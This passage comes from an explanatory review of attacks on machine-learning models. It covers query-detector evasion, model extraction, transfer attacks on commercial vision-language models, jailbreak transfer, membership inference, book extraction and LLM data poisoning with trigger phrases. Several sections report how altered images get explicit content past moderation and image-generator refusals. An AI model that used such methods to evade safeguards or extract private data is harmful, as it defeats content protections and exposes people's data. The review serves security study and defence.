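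Another defence is to examine the queries together. An attack of 2,000 queries consists of 2,000 almost identical images, which hardly any ordinary user would send. Chen, Carlini and Wagner, in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, point out that earlier defences examined each input in isolation, although a company that hosts its own model can keep a history of each user's queries. It can then block an account that sends many near-copies, without deciding whether any one of them is malicious. Comparing each new image with everything a large service has received takes a lot of computing, and *Blacklight* (2020) proposes a defence of this type intended to work at scale.

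The cautious searches that avoid flagged queries, and therefore bans, seem especially easy for such a detector to catch, because they leave hundreds of blends of the same two pictures in the query history.

A detector that flags similar queries needs a threshold for similarity, and attackers can find it by submitting pairs of harmless images that are more and more alike until the service flags them. They can then keep their later queries just far enough apart to avoid detection. Larger changes between queries give a coarser estimate of the gradient, so the attack takes longer, but it may still work. Attackers can also divide the queries among several accounts, which defeats a detector that checks each account separately. The company can respond by comparing queries across all accounts or by treating more images as similar, but it will then flag more innocent users, such as a photographer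 who uploads twenty shots of the same scene.

Success against standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector works, because those attacks aren't designed to avoid detection. In a useful test, the attacker has several accounts and full knowledge of the detector. Even then, a detector that looks for repeated queries can't catch an attacker who succeeds on the first attempt.

### Copying the model first

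The attacks described so far use queries to alter one particular input, and most of the work has to be repeated for the next input. In model extraction, the attacker sends the target a large and varied set of inputs, records the answers, and trains a surrogate model to give the same answers. The attacker can then use the surrogate for any number of inputs.

The copy doesn't have to be very good. In *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017), researchers trained classifiers through Google's Prediction API, which Google has since replaced, and then attacked them as outsiders, using 1,000 queries per classifier. On a set of spam emails, their copy was only 48.1% accurate, but every attack they prepared with it succeeded. Suya and colleagues give a reason to expect this. An attacker who wants adversarial examples only needs a copy with weaknesses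 similar to the target's, not one that agrees with the target everywhere.

Spam data of that kind is simple, and images require far more queries. According to Suya and colleagues, simple methods of training a surrogate on the target's answers fail for complex image classification. More advanced methods use a second model to generate the queries, so the attacker doesn't need any suitable data. One of the best of these methods needed at least 4 million queries to copy models that sort tiny pictures into ten classes.

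At $1 per 1,000 queries, 4 million queries would cost $4,000. Sent one at a time, at half a second each, they would take 23 days. The same number would be enough for 2,000 separate attacks of 2,000 queries each, so extracting a copy of the model this way is worthwhile only for someone who wants thousands of adversarial examples or wants the copy for another reason, such as selling a rival product. Examples made on the copy also might not work on the original.

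Extraction is harder than the other attacks to catch with a detector for clusters of near-identical queries, because its queries should be as varied as possible. A company would have to notice the volume of queries instead, and an attacker with many accounts can hide some of that. Most attackers can get a surrogate much more cheaply by downloading a public model that resembles the target.

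## Can an attack succeed without any output from the target?

An attack can succeed without any output from the target, at least with images. An attacker can alter a picture using models that anyone can download, and the picture has a fair chance of working the first time it is sent to a commercial model. The attacker usually can't tell beforehand whether a particular picture will work. Attacks that try to make a model break its rules carry over to other models less well than attacks that make it misread a picture.

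### Why an example made on one model fools another

Image classifiers trained by two companies will have different weights, but they learn from similar photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that a classifier uses any pattern that helps it predict the right label, including faint patterns that mean nothing to a person. A small change to an image can reverse such a pattern. If both companies' models rely on the same pattern, the same change will fool both.

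Ilyas and colleagues supported this with an experiment. They altered ordinary pictures very slightly so that a classifier put each one in a wrong class, and then labelled each picture with that wrong class. To a person, the collection looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. A new model trained only on this collection still did well on normal, correctly labelled pictures. Since the visible content of the training pictures didn't match their labels, the faint changes must have carried real information about the classes. The researchers accept that some adversarial examples have other causes.

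When two models share features, their gradients partly point the same way. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much of an attack survives the move from a surrogate to the target. For small changes, the rise in the target's error is roughly

ε × G × cos θ,

where ε is the budget, measured as the overall length of the change, G is the length of the target's gradient, and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the attack is as strong as a white-box one. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the attack does nothing.

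Suppose the spammer from the first section trains a surrogate on their own mail and gets the weights 1, 1, 2 and −1, while the target's weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2. The surrogate's weight for email length has the wrong sign, and the cosine between the two sets of weights is about 0.80. With the earlier limit of 0.05 per feature, an attack prepared on this surrogate lowers the target's score by 0.3 instead of 0.4. That brings the score to exactly zero, and the filter still blocks the email. A larger budget can make up for an imperfect surrogate. If the spammer can move each feature by 0.1, the score falls to −0.3 and the email goes through.

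With images, even a poor surrogate is useful. A surrogate with a cosine of only 0.1 keeps a tenth of the 388-fold advantage over random noise calculated in the first section, so its attack is still about 39 times as strong.

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on small models, including some that classified handwritten digits. They trained the target and the surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 digits and never queried the target. Simpler surrogates tended to work better, because a complex model has more quirks specific to its training data, and an attack can exploit those. They also note that an example transfers better if the attacker pushes it well past the surrogate's decision boundary instead of stopping as soon as the surrogate's answer changes. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) uses the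 same explanation for much larger models.

### Why several surrogates work better than one

A surrogate's gradient reflects both features that the target shares and quirks of the surrogate's own training. An attacker with only one surrogate can't separate the two, but an attacker with several can look for a change to the input that fools them all. When the surrogates' gradients are combined, the quirks mostly cancel because they point in different directions, while the shared part adds up.

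Suppose the accidental part of each surrogate's gradient is twice as long as the shared part. The cosine between one surrogate's gradient and the shared direction is about 0.45. Averaging three surrogates raises it to 0.65, and averaging ten raises it to 0.85. The last two figures assume that the accidental parts are unrelated, so they are too high if the surrogates all descend from the same model.

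*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that adversarial examples made with existing methods often caused other models to give a wrong answer, but almost never the one the attacker wanted. Many examples made by attacking several surrogate models at once did produce the intended answer, and some fooled the commercial image classifier Clarifai.com.

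More recent tests show a similar gain. In a small supplementary test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded about 13% or 16% of the time with one surrogate, depending on which was used, and about 41% with both. Adding two more raised this only to about 45%. The paper suggests that the attack mostly exploits what the surrogates have in common with CLIP, a widely used family of public models that learn from pictures and their captions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, are more optimistic about large collections of surrogates and report success rates over 90% on GPT-4o. GPT-4o is now several generations old, but attackers have used the same approach on its successors.

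### Six commercial models and a method from 2016

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They used an old method so that their results would show the least an attacker could achieve. The title refers to the harm done when a trusted assistant misreads a picture and so confidently repeats a falsehood.

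The attacker chooses a source picture x, which people will see, and a target picture t, which the model should perceive instead. The surrogates are public CLIP image encoders. Each one turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content, and similar pictures get similar lists. The attacker looks for a change d that makes

Σ sim(fᵢ(x + d), fᵢ(t))

as large as possible within the budget, where fᵢ is one of the encoders and sim is the cosine between two lists. Zhang and colleagues did this with 15,000 steps of Projected Gradient Descent, randomly transforming the picture along the way to help the result transfer. In most tests they changed no pixel value by more than 8 levels out of 255. The target can also be a phrase, since CLIP describes captions with the same kind of list.

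In one test, researchers altered eight photographs of well-known events, including the first Moon landing and the attacks of 11 September 2001, to match the phrase "fake news". They then asked each model five times whether the event was real. In another test, they altered a photograph of each of ten celebrities to resemble each of the other nine, making 90 pictures.

| Model | Called the event fake | Named the intended wrong person | Failed to name the right person |
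|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | Declines to name people | Declines to name people |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Declines to name people | Declines to name people |

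Hiding a person's identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. The models that decline to name people could also be fooled. When the researchers altered a screenshot of an article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both identified him as Elon Musk in every attempt, even though the text gave Ahn's name.

Attacks that evaded filters had the highest success rates. Zhang and colleagues took ten explicit pictures that two commercial detectors flagged with more than 98% average confidence, and altered them to resemble dolls and teddy bears. Both detectors then rated the pictures neutral. Three image generators that had refused to make cartoon versions of the originals now accepted most of the altered pictures. Grok's generator accepted 100% of those disguised as dolls and 84% of those disguised as teddy bears, OpenAI's accepted 96%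 and 92%, and Google's accepted 94% and 70%. The cartoons still showed the explicit content. The researchers infer that the attack gets past the part of the system that screens requests, while the part that draws still works from what is visible. Google's generator also accepted 86% of requests to edit disguised photographs of public figures, which it normally refuses to edit.

Zhang and colleagues report success rates from 22% to 100% across the identity and explicit-picture tests. The lowest rate is for getting Gemini 3.1 Pro to name the intended wrong celebrity, and the highest is for getting Grok's generator to accept the doll pictures. The range therefore reflects differences between tasks as well as between models.

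Some of the single demonstrations are closer to what a criminal might try. All the models recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one, but they switched to the $50 watch after the researchers altered its picture to resemble a Rolex. Five of six models said that Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, was safe during pregnancy when its picture was altered to resemble a prenatal supplement. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised the drug and gave a warning.

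### Where the attacks failed

Prominent text was a major obstacle. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a news screenshot, every model relied on the article's text instead of the false face. Altering the whole screenshot worked, except when the user asked what the article said about the person. For the medicine boxes, the researchers had to raise the limit from the usual 8 brightness levels to 32.

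Long answers could also give the attack away. Grok recommended a worn-out pair of shoes over a new pair, but mentioned their "Air Jordan styling", which might puzzle someone looking at shoes with no brand. An attacker can ask for a one-sentence answer if they write the question, but not if they only supply the picture.

However well an attack works, it can't make a model state some false claims, because the model answers honestly about what it perceives. A chatbot with access to the news won't say that Elon Musk died today just because it sees his photograph. The researchers got around this by showing a headline about a dead billionaire, altered so that the model perceived it as a picture of Musk, and asking "who is it?" The model's answer was misleading only to someone who could read the headline.

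People could also sometimes see the changes when they reached 8 brightness levels. At 4 levels, attempts to make a model name a chosen celebrity almost never worked, although one altered watch picture did change most models' recommendations. When the researchers started from random noise and optimised it to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", a smoking figure and fragments of the words appeared. This suggests that the changes that transfer best partly depict the content the attacker is aiming for, which makes them hard to hide. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had argued that the faint patterns behind adversarial examples are built from the same underlying patterns as features people can recognise.

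An altered picture can fool a model even when the alteration leaves visible traces. Claude, Grok and ChatGPT described two different people when shown an original and its altered version side by side. When the researchers then asked which picture was the manipulated one, the models chose correctly. A platform might use this ability to detect attacks, but it would have to check every picture, and attackers would adapt.

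### Newer models and stronger attacks

Commercial models have changed since those tests. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, compared seven transfer attacks on ten recent commercial models. They counted an attack as successful if a language model judged the target's description of the altered picture similar enough to its description of the picture the attacker wanted it to see.

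Older attacks seem to work less well as models change. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Nie and colleagues ran the same attack with the same three surrogates and got 29.1% on GPT-5.4 and an average of 36.2% across the ten models. The two papers may have scored success differently, so the actual drop could be smaller than the difference between these figures.

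Nie and colleagues' own attack averaged 77.1%, again with those three surrogates. Earlier attacks compared pictures using only the surrogate's final output. The new one also uses several of the layers just before it, which in some cases resemble the other model's layers more closely. On six of the models, the average success rate still dropped from 81.4% with a budget of 16 brightness levels to 47.7% with a budget of 8.

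They also tested the attack on content moderation by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% afterwards, while Claude's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The attack's success rate on picture descriptions rose from 64% to 70% when GPT-5.5 had more time to reason. These figures come from the attack's developers, but together with the results from Zhang and colleagues, they make it hard to argue that secret weights keep commercial models safe.

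### Jailbreaks carry over less well

Zhang and colleagues point out that images designed to jailbreak a model or give it hidden instructions transfer unreliably to other models. They suggest that images designed to make a model see the wrong thing transfer better because different models represent images in similar ways. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, also found that jailbreak images tend to depend on features of the model they were made on, so they often fail on others.

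Computed text has the same weakness. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, studied strings of apparent nonsense that an attacker adds to a forbidden request. In one example, they made a string using a version of Meta's Llama 2 and tried it on a larger version. To estimate how much each part of the text affected the model's reading of the user's intent, they removed that part and measured the change. The string accounted for 63% of the total effect on the original model but only 35% on the larger one, which detected the harmful request and refused. Rearranging the string reduced its share to 40% even on the original model, so its effect apparently depended on very specific details of that model.

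Llama 2 dates from 2023, and this is a single worked example. The finding also applies only to strings that a program has fitted to one model, not to jailbreaks in general. Lin and colleagues report better transfer from replacing words in the request with synonyms than from adding a string. Participants in the 2025 agent contest succeeded against every model, but they could read the replies and adjust their attempts.

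### Can an attacker predict what will work?

An attacker can't tell from a success rate of 80% over a thousand pictures whether one particular picture will work. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that this makes transfer nearly useless to anyone who can't risk failing. Their example is a person trying to pass an airport's face recognition system undetected. If the disguise has an 80% chance of working, the person has a one in five chance of being caught.

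One experiment tested how well an attacker could predict success under favourable conditions. The researchers trained one surrogate and 100 targets to read handwritten digits. All the models had the same design and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights. On average, an adversarial example from the surrogate fooled 8% of the targets. In a similar experiment with small colour pictures, it fooled 36%.

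The choice of surrogate also mattered. Katzir and Elovici prepared matching examples on two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights. Among examples that fooled at least one target, the two surrogates gave the same result only 27% of the time. In another experiment, examples made on a neural network fooled 74% of targets that were random forests, a different type of model, but success on one type was a poor guide to success on the other.

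The low success rates probably exaggerate the difficulty. Katzir and Elovici used models that are tiny by current standards, a single surrogate, and a version of HopSkipJump, which leaves examples very close to the decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues explain that examples pushed further past the boundary transfer better. Still, better methods only improve the odds. Even the strongest attack tested by Nie and colleagues failed on nearly a quarter of pictures, and their results give an attacker no way to predict which ones.

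Katzir and Elovici go too far when they conclude that transfer is not much of a threat to real systems. Their argument assumes an attacker who must be nearly certain that the attack will succeed, and many attackers don't need that certainty.

### When a failed attempt matters

A seller who wants a shopping assistant to recommend a watch can upload a new picture if the first one doesn't work. If each picture independently has a 22% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is over 70% in five tries and about 92% in ten. In practice, the chances aren't fully independent. Katzir and Elovici found that different alterations of the same digit tended to have similar success rates, so the seller would probably do better to change the photograph or the target than to recompute the alteration.

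Someone spreading false news doesn't need most attempts to work. A failed post does them little harm, and one confident wrong answer from a chatbot may be enough to get people sharing it.

Many attackers can also test a picture first, either through the model supplier's interface or, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, on a private social media account. This would no longer be a no-box attack, but it would take only a few queries instead of thousands. The supplier may still update the model between the test and the attack.

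Unpredictability is a serious obstacle for an attacker who has one attempt, no way to test it, and a lot to lose. The traveller at the airport and a spy whose failed attack could expose months of preparation are both in this position. An outsider attacking a company's internal model may be too, unless they know which public model it was built on. These attackers need better odds than their other options offer, but not the absolute certainty that Katzir and Elovici demand, because a forged passport or a bribed guard can also fail. Without a test, though, they have little basis for estimating the odds of a transfer attack.

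## Does the attacker need the training data, and does its sensitivity matter?

An attacker who wants to fool a model rarely needs its training data, although similar data often helps. The data's sensitivity matters more when the attacker wants the data itself. People often confuse these two goals. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) shows that an attacker can fool medical models without medical images, despite an expectation that the privacy of those images would limit attacks. An attacker could also add harmful examples to the data before training, which doesn't require reading any of it.

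### What an evasion attack needs

An attacker who has the target model's weights or can query it can alter one input at a time without any training data. Data matters mainly to an attacker who has to train a surrogate model or wants one alteration that works on many inputs.

Minagi and colleagues computed such an alteration, a single faint pattern to add to any medical image. They had the weights of models for diagnosing skin, eye and lung disease, but used 100,000 everyday photographs in place of medical images. The pattern changed about 80% of the answers on skin pictures and about 50% on chest X-rays. Patterns computed from medical images worked better. The X-ray figure understates the danger because the pattern made the model call most X-rays normal, and half the test X-rays were already normal, so it hid most of the pneumonia cases. The attack worked better because the models had been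 trained on everyday photographs before medical images.

An attacker without the weights needs a surrogate model, but can usually train one on data similar to the target's training data. Demontis and colleagues' attacks transferred even though the surrogate and the target were trained on different digit images. Grosse and colleagues write that an attacker may need some suitable images, but not the victim's training images.

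*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker's data differs from the target's training data. The researchers split three collections of medical images into halves with no patients in common, trained the target on one half, and prepared attacks without querying it. The table gives the target's AUC, which is the chance that the target ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, so a lower AUC means a stronger attack.

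| Surrogate | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Tissue samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, other patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different design, half as many other patients | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

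Keeping the training data private clearly helps the defender, but with X-rays and tissue samples it made little further difference once the surrogate had a different design from the target. Attacks barely affected targets trained from random weights on a tenth as much data, but some of those models were too poor for a hospital to use. On eye photographs, their AUC was only 0.61 before any attack. Targets first trained on everyday photographs reached 0.88 with the same small set of eye photographs, but an attack cut that to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same design and had also started from everyday photographs.

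All the models in the table started from random weights, and the attacks were simple, changing each pixel by at most about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. Attackers have better methods now. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) covers 3,500 combinations of medical dataset, model, attack and budget, but it focuses on differences between model designs, so the 2020 experiment is more direct evidence about private data.

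### Surrogates trained on unrelated or synthetic data

An attacker may not need data of the same kind as the model's training data. One approach is to train a program that alters any picture it is given. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) describes such programs trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images. They fooled classifiers of everyday photographs up to about 99% of the time, though typical rates were lower.

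*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) considers the opposite case, in which the attacker has only ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs, and a model trained on it, but wants to fool a classifier for some other kind of picture. *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) later compared this method with four others on classifiers that identify bird species, car models and aircraft. The classifiers were right 90.8% of the time on unaltered pictures. The three strongest methods reduced this to between 27% and 29%, while the weakest reduced it only to 75%. One of the strongest methods reduced a car classifier's accuracy to 4.8%, but a car classifier with a different design still got 47.6% right.

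These attacks probably work because most image models, even those built for different tasks, start by detecting edges, textures and simple shapes. An alteration that disrupts this detection can cause errors in whatever the model does next.

The accuracy figures count any wrong answer as a success for the attacker. Making a model give a particular wrong answer is especially hard if the attacker's program never trained on that category. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested this with 800 unfamiliar categories. Against models with defences, two earlier methods succeeded between 0.01% and 10.6% of the time. The paper's own method beat them by about 25 and 29 percentage points on one model without defences, so these attacks may be getting easier.

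Attackers can also make their own training pictures. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator with prompts such as "a photo of a church". They trained a surrogate on the resulting pictures, then had the target model label some of them and trained the surrogate further on those labels. With 5,000 queries, their surrogate for a model that sorts tiny pictures into ten classes was 81.5% accurate, compared with 93.9% for the original. One method in Suya and colleagues' review needed at least 4 million queries for the same kind of task. In another of Shi and Zhang's tests, the surrogate reached 80.6% before making any queries, so most of its accuracy came from the synthetic pictures.

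The copy also worked for evasion: after 150,000 queries, the best attack prepared on it fooled the target 70.8% of the time. Shi and colleagues report almost the same rate, 70.7%, for making the target give a wrong answer the attacker chose, which is surprising because that is normally much harder.

The reported success of attacks without real data can depend heavily on the test. *DaST* (2020), an early method of this type, reports 98.35% success against a model hosted on Microsoft's cloud. When Shi and colleagues tested it on the ten-class task with 150,000 queries, its success rate was about 12% at most on any of their three attack types. They had good reason to want a better source of pictures. Synthetic pictures still depend on real data, though, because image generators learn from enormous collections of photographs. The attacker benefits from those photographs without having to collect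 them. A generator will be much less useful for subjects that are rare in its training data.

### Where private data gets in the way

An attacker needs to know the target's categories to ask an image generator for pictures of each one. *DST* (2022) criticises earlier attacks for assuming that the attacker knows how many categories there are. If the target returns labels, an attacker can learn them by sending varied inputs. This is harder if the only visible result is a delayed payment or a rejected application. An attacker who wants any wrong answer may not need the labels, but a fraudster who needs a particular decision probably does.

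Private data also matters when the model uses features that outsiders can't calculate. The toy spam filter compares each email with the recipient's earlier correspondence, which the spammer doesn't have. If the spammer leaves that feature alone and moves the other three by 0.05 each, the score falls by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.3, to exactly zero, and the filter still blocks the email. Moving them by 0.06 each would get the email through, so slightly larger changes make up for the missing feature here. But a bank's fraud model may use hundreds of features calculated from customers' histories, and an outsider may not know what most of them are.

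Specialised sensors can also make it harder to build a useful surrogate. One trained on ordinary photographs may have little in common with a model that reads an unusual type of scan, and a hospital's software may process the scan before the model receives it. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* advises developers to withhold details of their scanning methods, protocols and the public datasets they used, but not to hide how they evaluated the system, since others need that information to check that it is safe. Withholding those details makes a surrogate harder to build, but gives little protection if an attacker can query the model freely.

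### Working out whether a record was in the data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. Models often give more confident answers on examples they trained on. But confidence alone is poor evidence, because some records are easy to classify even if the model never trained on them.

A stronger attack allows for this by comparing the target with reference models that the attacker trains, some with the record and some without it. The attacker then calculates the likelihood ratio

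Λ = P(output | record in the training data) / P(output | record not in the training data).

Suppose the target gives the record's correct label a confidence above 0.99. If 40% of the reference models trained on the record do the same, but only 2% of those trained without it do, Λ is 20. The attacker guesses that the record was in the training data if Λ is above a chosen threshold.

Training reference models takes a lot of compute, so some versions of the attack use less. For text, *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) describes dividing the target model's probability for a passage by that of a single reference model. This helps the attacker avoid mistaking a passage for training data when any model would assign it a high probability. The threshold in this version allows a false-positive rate of around 10%, so the attack wrongly flags about one in ten records that were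 not in the training data.

An attack's average accuracy can be a poor guide to the harm it does. The table compares two imaginary attacks on 1,000 people whose records were in the training data and 1,000 whose records were not.

| | Broad attack | Cautious attack |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 600 | 50 |
| Non-members flagged | 400 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 52.5% |
| Share of flagged people who are members | 60% | 98% |

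The cautious attack is barely better than random guessing overall, but it identifies 50 people as members of the training data with near certainty. Researchers therefore also report how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate.

Real attackers may face much worse odds, since most people they check won't have been in the training data. If they test 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members, the broad attack flags 40,200 people, of whom about 1.5% are members. The cautious attack flags 149, of whom about a third are members. A one-in-three chance may be enough for a blackmailer, but it wouldn't prove that a particular person's record was in the data.

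In the Grosse survey, 37.3% of respondents let third parties submit inputs and see outputs as membership inference requires. An attacker could try the attack on these respondents' models, but the figure doesn't measure how many would reveal anything.

### Results on language models

Many researchers have reported that they could tell which texts a language model had trained on, but some of the tests were misleading. One popular test used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that a simple program can separate these groups by their words, without access to the language model. The program identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate, far better than the best attack proposed for that test.

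Wang and colleagues designed a fairer test. Developers shuffle training text, so the text a partly trained model has already processed should be similar to the text still to come. The researchers took copies of Pythia, a family of public models, saved most of the way through their first pass over the data, and tried six published attacks to tell the processed text from the unprocessed text. None did significantly better than chance on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

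*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat more leakage. It tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, using carefully matched members and non-members. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68, which here is the chance of ranking a random member above a random non-member. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text. The attacks became more accurate as the models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion weights, but not from 13 billion to 32 billion. Using unmatched groups of text changed AUCs by as much as 0.42.

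*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports critics' argument that removing the differences between the two groups departs from the standard way of testing membership inference. A real attacker could use an article's date as a clue, but the date doesn't come from the model, so it is no evidence that the model leaks anything.

The weak results might also reflect weak attacks. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using the full likelihood-ratio method and training more than 4,000 reference models. Their attack beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 on models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the text. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked most likely to be members, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected by chance, so the attack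 was useful but far from reliable. The largest model had about a billion weights, which is small by current standards.

Repeated training increased the risk. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass over the training data to 0.797 after ten. The reassuring results may therefore not hold for smaller models trained on sensitive records. For example, the medical models that Minagi and colleagues fine-tuned were trained for 50 passes over a few thousand images. However, most of the attacks on language models use the probabilities of individual words, which many chatbots don't return.

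### Getting the model to repeat its data

Training-data extraction means getting a model to reproduce text it has memorised. A text that is easy to identify as part of the training data isn't necessarily easy to extract. Hayes and colleagues estimate that, even for the most extractable of the 713 texts they correctly identified, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

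Some commercial models, however, have reproduced most of a famous book. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025 with only a paying customer's access. They measured how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* each model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. The results were 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 needed a jailbreak first.

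Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised well. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. All four models now have successors, but the experiments show that a commercial model's safeguards don't always prevent large-scale copying.

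The result is alarming for publishers, but less so for someone whose medical letter appeared only once in the training data. A famous book probably appears there many times, in full and in quotations, and the researchers could check the output against the real book. An attacker looking for an unknown person's diagnosis might get a convincing letter and have no way to tell whether it was real.

Sensitive data raises the harm from membership inference and extraction, but it doesn't make evasion easier. If a hospital could train its model on equally good public scans instead of its patients' scans, attackers would have less private data to steal but could build a surrogate model more easily.

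### Adding to the data

An attacker who can't read the training data may still be able to poison it. In the Grosse survey, 71.6% of respondents kept their training data inaccessible to third parties, but only 47.1% of those said none of it came from public sources. An attacker may need to change very little of the training data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports the largest experiments of this kind up to then. Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a simple hidden behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase, in language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough but 100 were not, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest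 models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The experiments don't show whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models or more complicated behaviour.

### A hospital and a shop

Suppose a hospital trains a model from scratch on its own patients' eye photographs to decide which patients from outside clinics need treatment for diabetic eye disease. An online shop trains another to tag product photographs that sellers upload. A dishonest clinic earns a fee for each patient the hospital accepts, and a dishonest seller wants cheap shoes to appear under a more expensive category.

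The clinic can train a surrogate on public eye photographs, but it doesn't know the hospital's model design or have its data. In the 2020 experiment, attacks made with a surrogate that had a different design and was trained on half as much data, from other patients, lowered the target's AUC only from 0.86 to 0.80. The clinic might get a few extra patients accepted, but it couldn't count on any particular photograph working. It could do better by learning from the hospital's decisions, although a series of strange referrals might attract attention.

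The seller has an easier start because the shop's menu lists the categories and its website has many suitable pictures. Even without those, attacks prepared on everyday photographs cut the accuracy of the bird, car and aircraft classifiers from about 91% to under 30%. Those attacks could change each pixel about four times as much as the attacks on eye photographs, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The seller also needs one particular wrong tag, but can keep uploading new pictures at little risk.

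Membership inference would do much more harm at the hospital than at the shop. If everyone in the training data had diabetes, an employer who had an applicant's eye photograph could use the model to look for evidence that the applicant had it too. The employer would need access to the model's outputs, preferably with confidence scores, and could still get the wrong answer. At the shop, the same attack would usually reveal only that the model was trained on a picture already on the website. It would matter more if the shop had also used photographs that customers sent in privately.

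The seller may also be able to poison the shop's model by listing products, if the shop trains on new listings. Keeping the shop's existing training pictures private would do little to stop the seller, who can copy similar ones from the website and upload new ones. An outsider would find it harder to add labelled photographs to the hospital's collection.

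## Are fine-tuned public models easier to attack than models trained from scratch?

A model fine-tuned from a public one is usually easier to attack than one trained from scratch, provided the attacker knows or can guess which public model the company started from. The attacker can then prepare the attack on that public model, which closely resembles the target, without querying the target. If the target was trained from scratch, the attacker has no such public model to use, but can still query the target or transfer attacks developed on other models.

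A backbone is a publicly released model, trained on a large, general dataset, that others use to build their own models. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on data for a particular task. In the Grosse survey, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned third-party models. A bespoke model is one that an organisation trains from scratch or has someone else train for it.

### Why weaknesses survive fine-tuning

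An image backbone turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content. A company can add a small classifier that maps these features to the company's own categories, such as "damaged parcel". The kind of fine-tuning that needs the least computation trains only the new classifier and leaves the backbone's weights frozen. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) fine-tuned a public model with 156 layers this way, and almost 99% of the resulting model's layers were identical to the public ones.

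The company's model computes h(B(x)), where x is the picture, B is the backbone and h is the company's classifier. Changing the picture can affect the answer only by changing B(x), and the attacker can calculate the change in B(x) exactly because B is public. ResNet-50, for example, turns a picture made of 150,528 numbers into 2,048 features. A small change to the picture can be made in 150,528 independent directions, at most 2,048 of which affect the features. The attacker can find these directions without knowing h. A model trained from scratch has such directions too, but an outsider can't calculate them.

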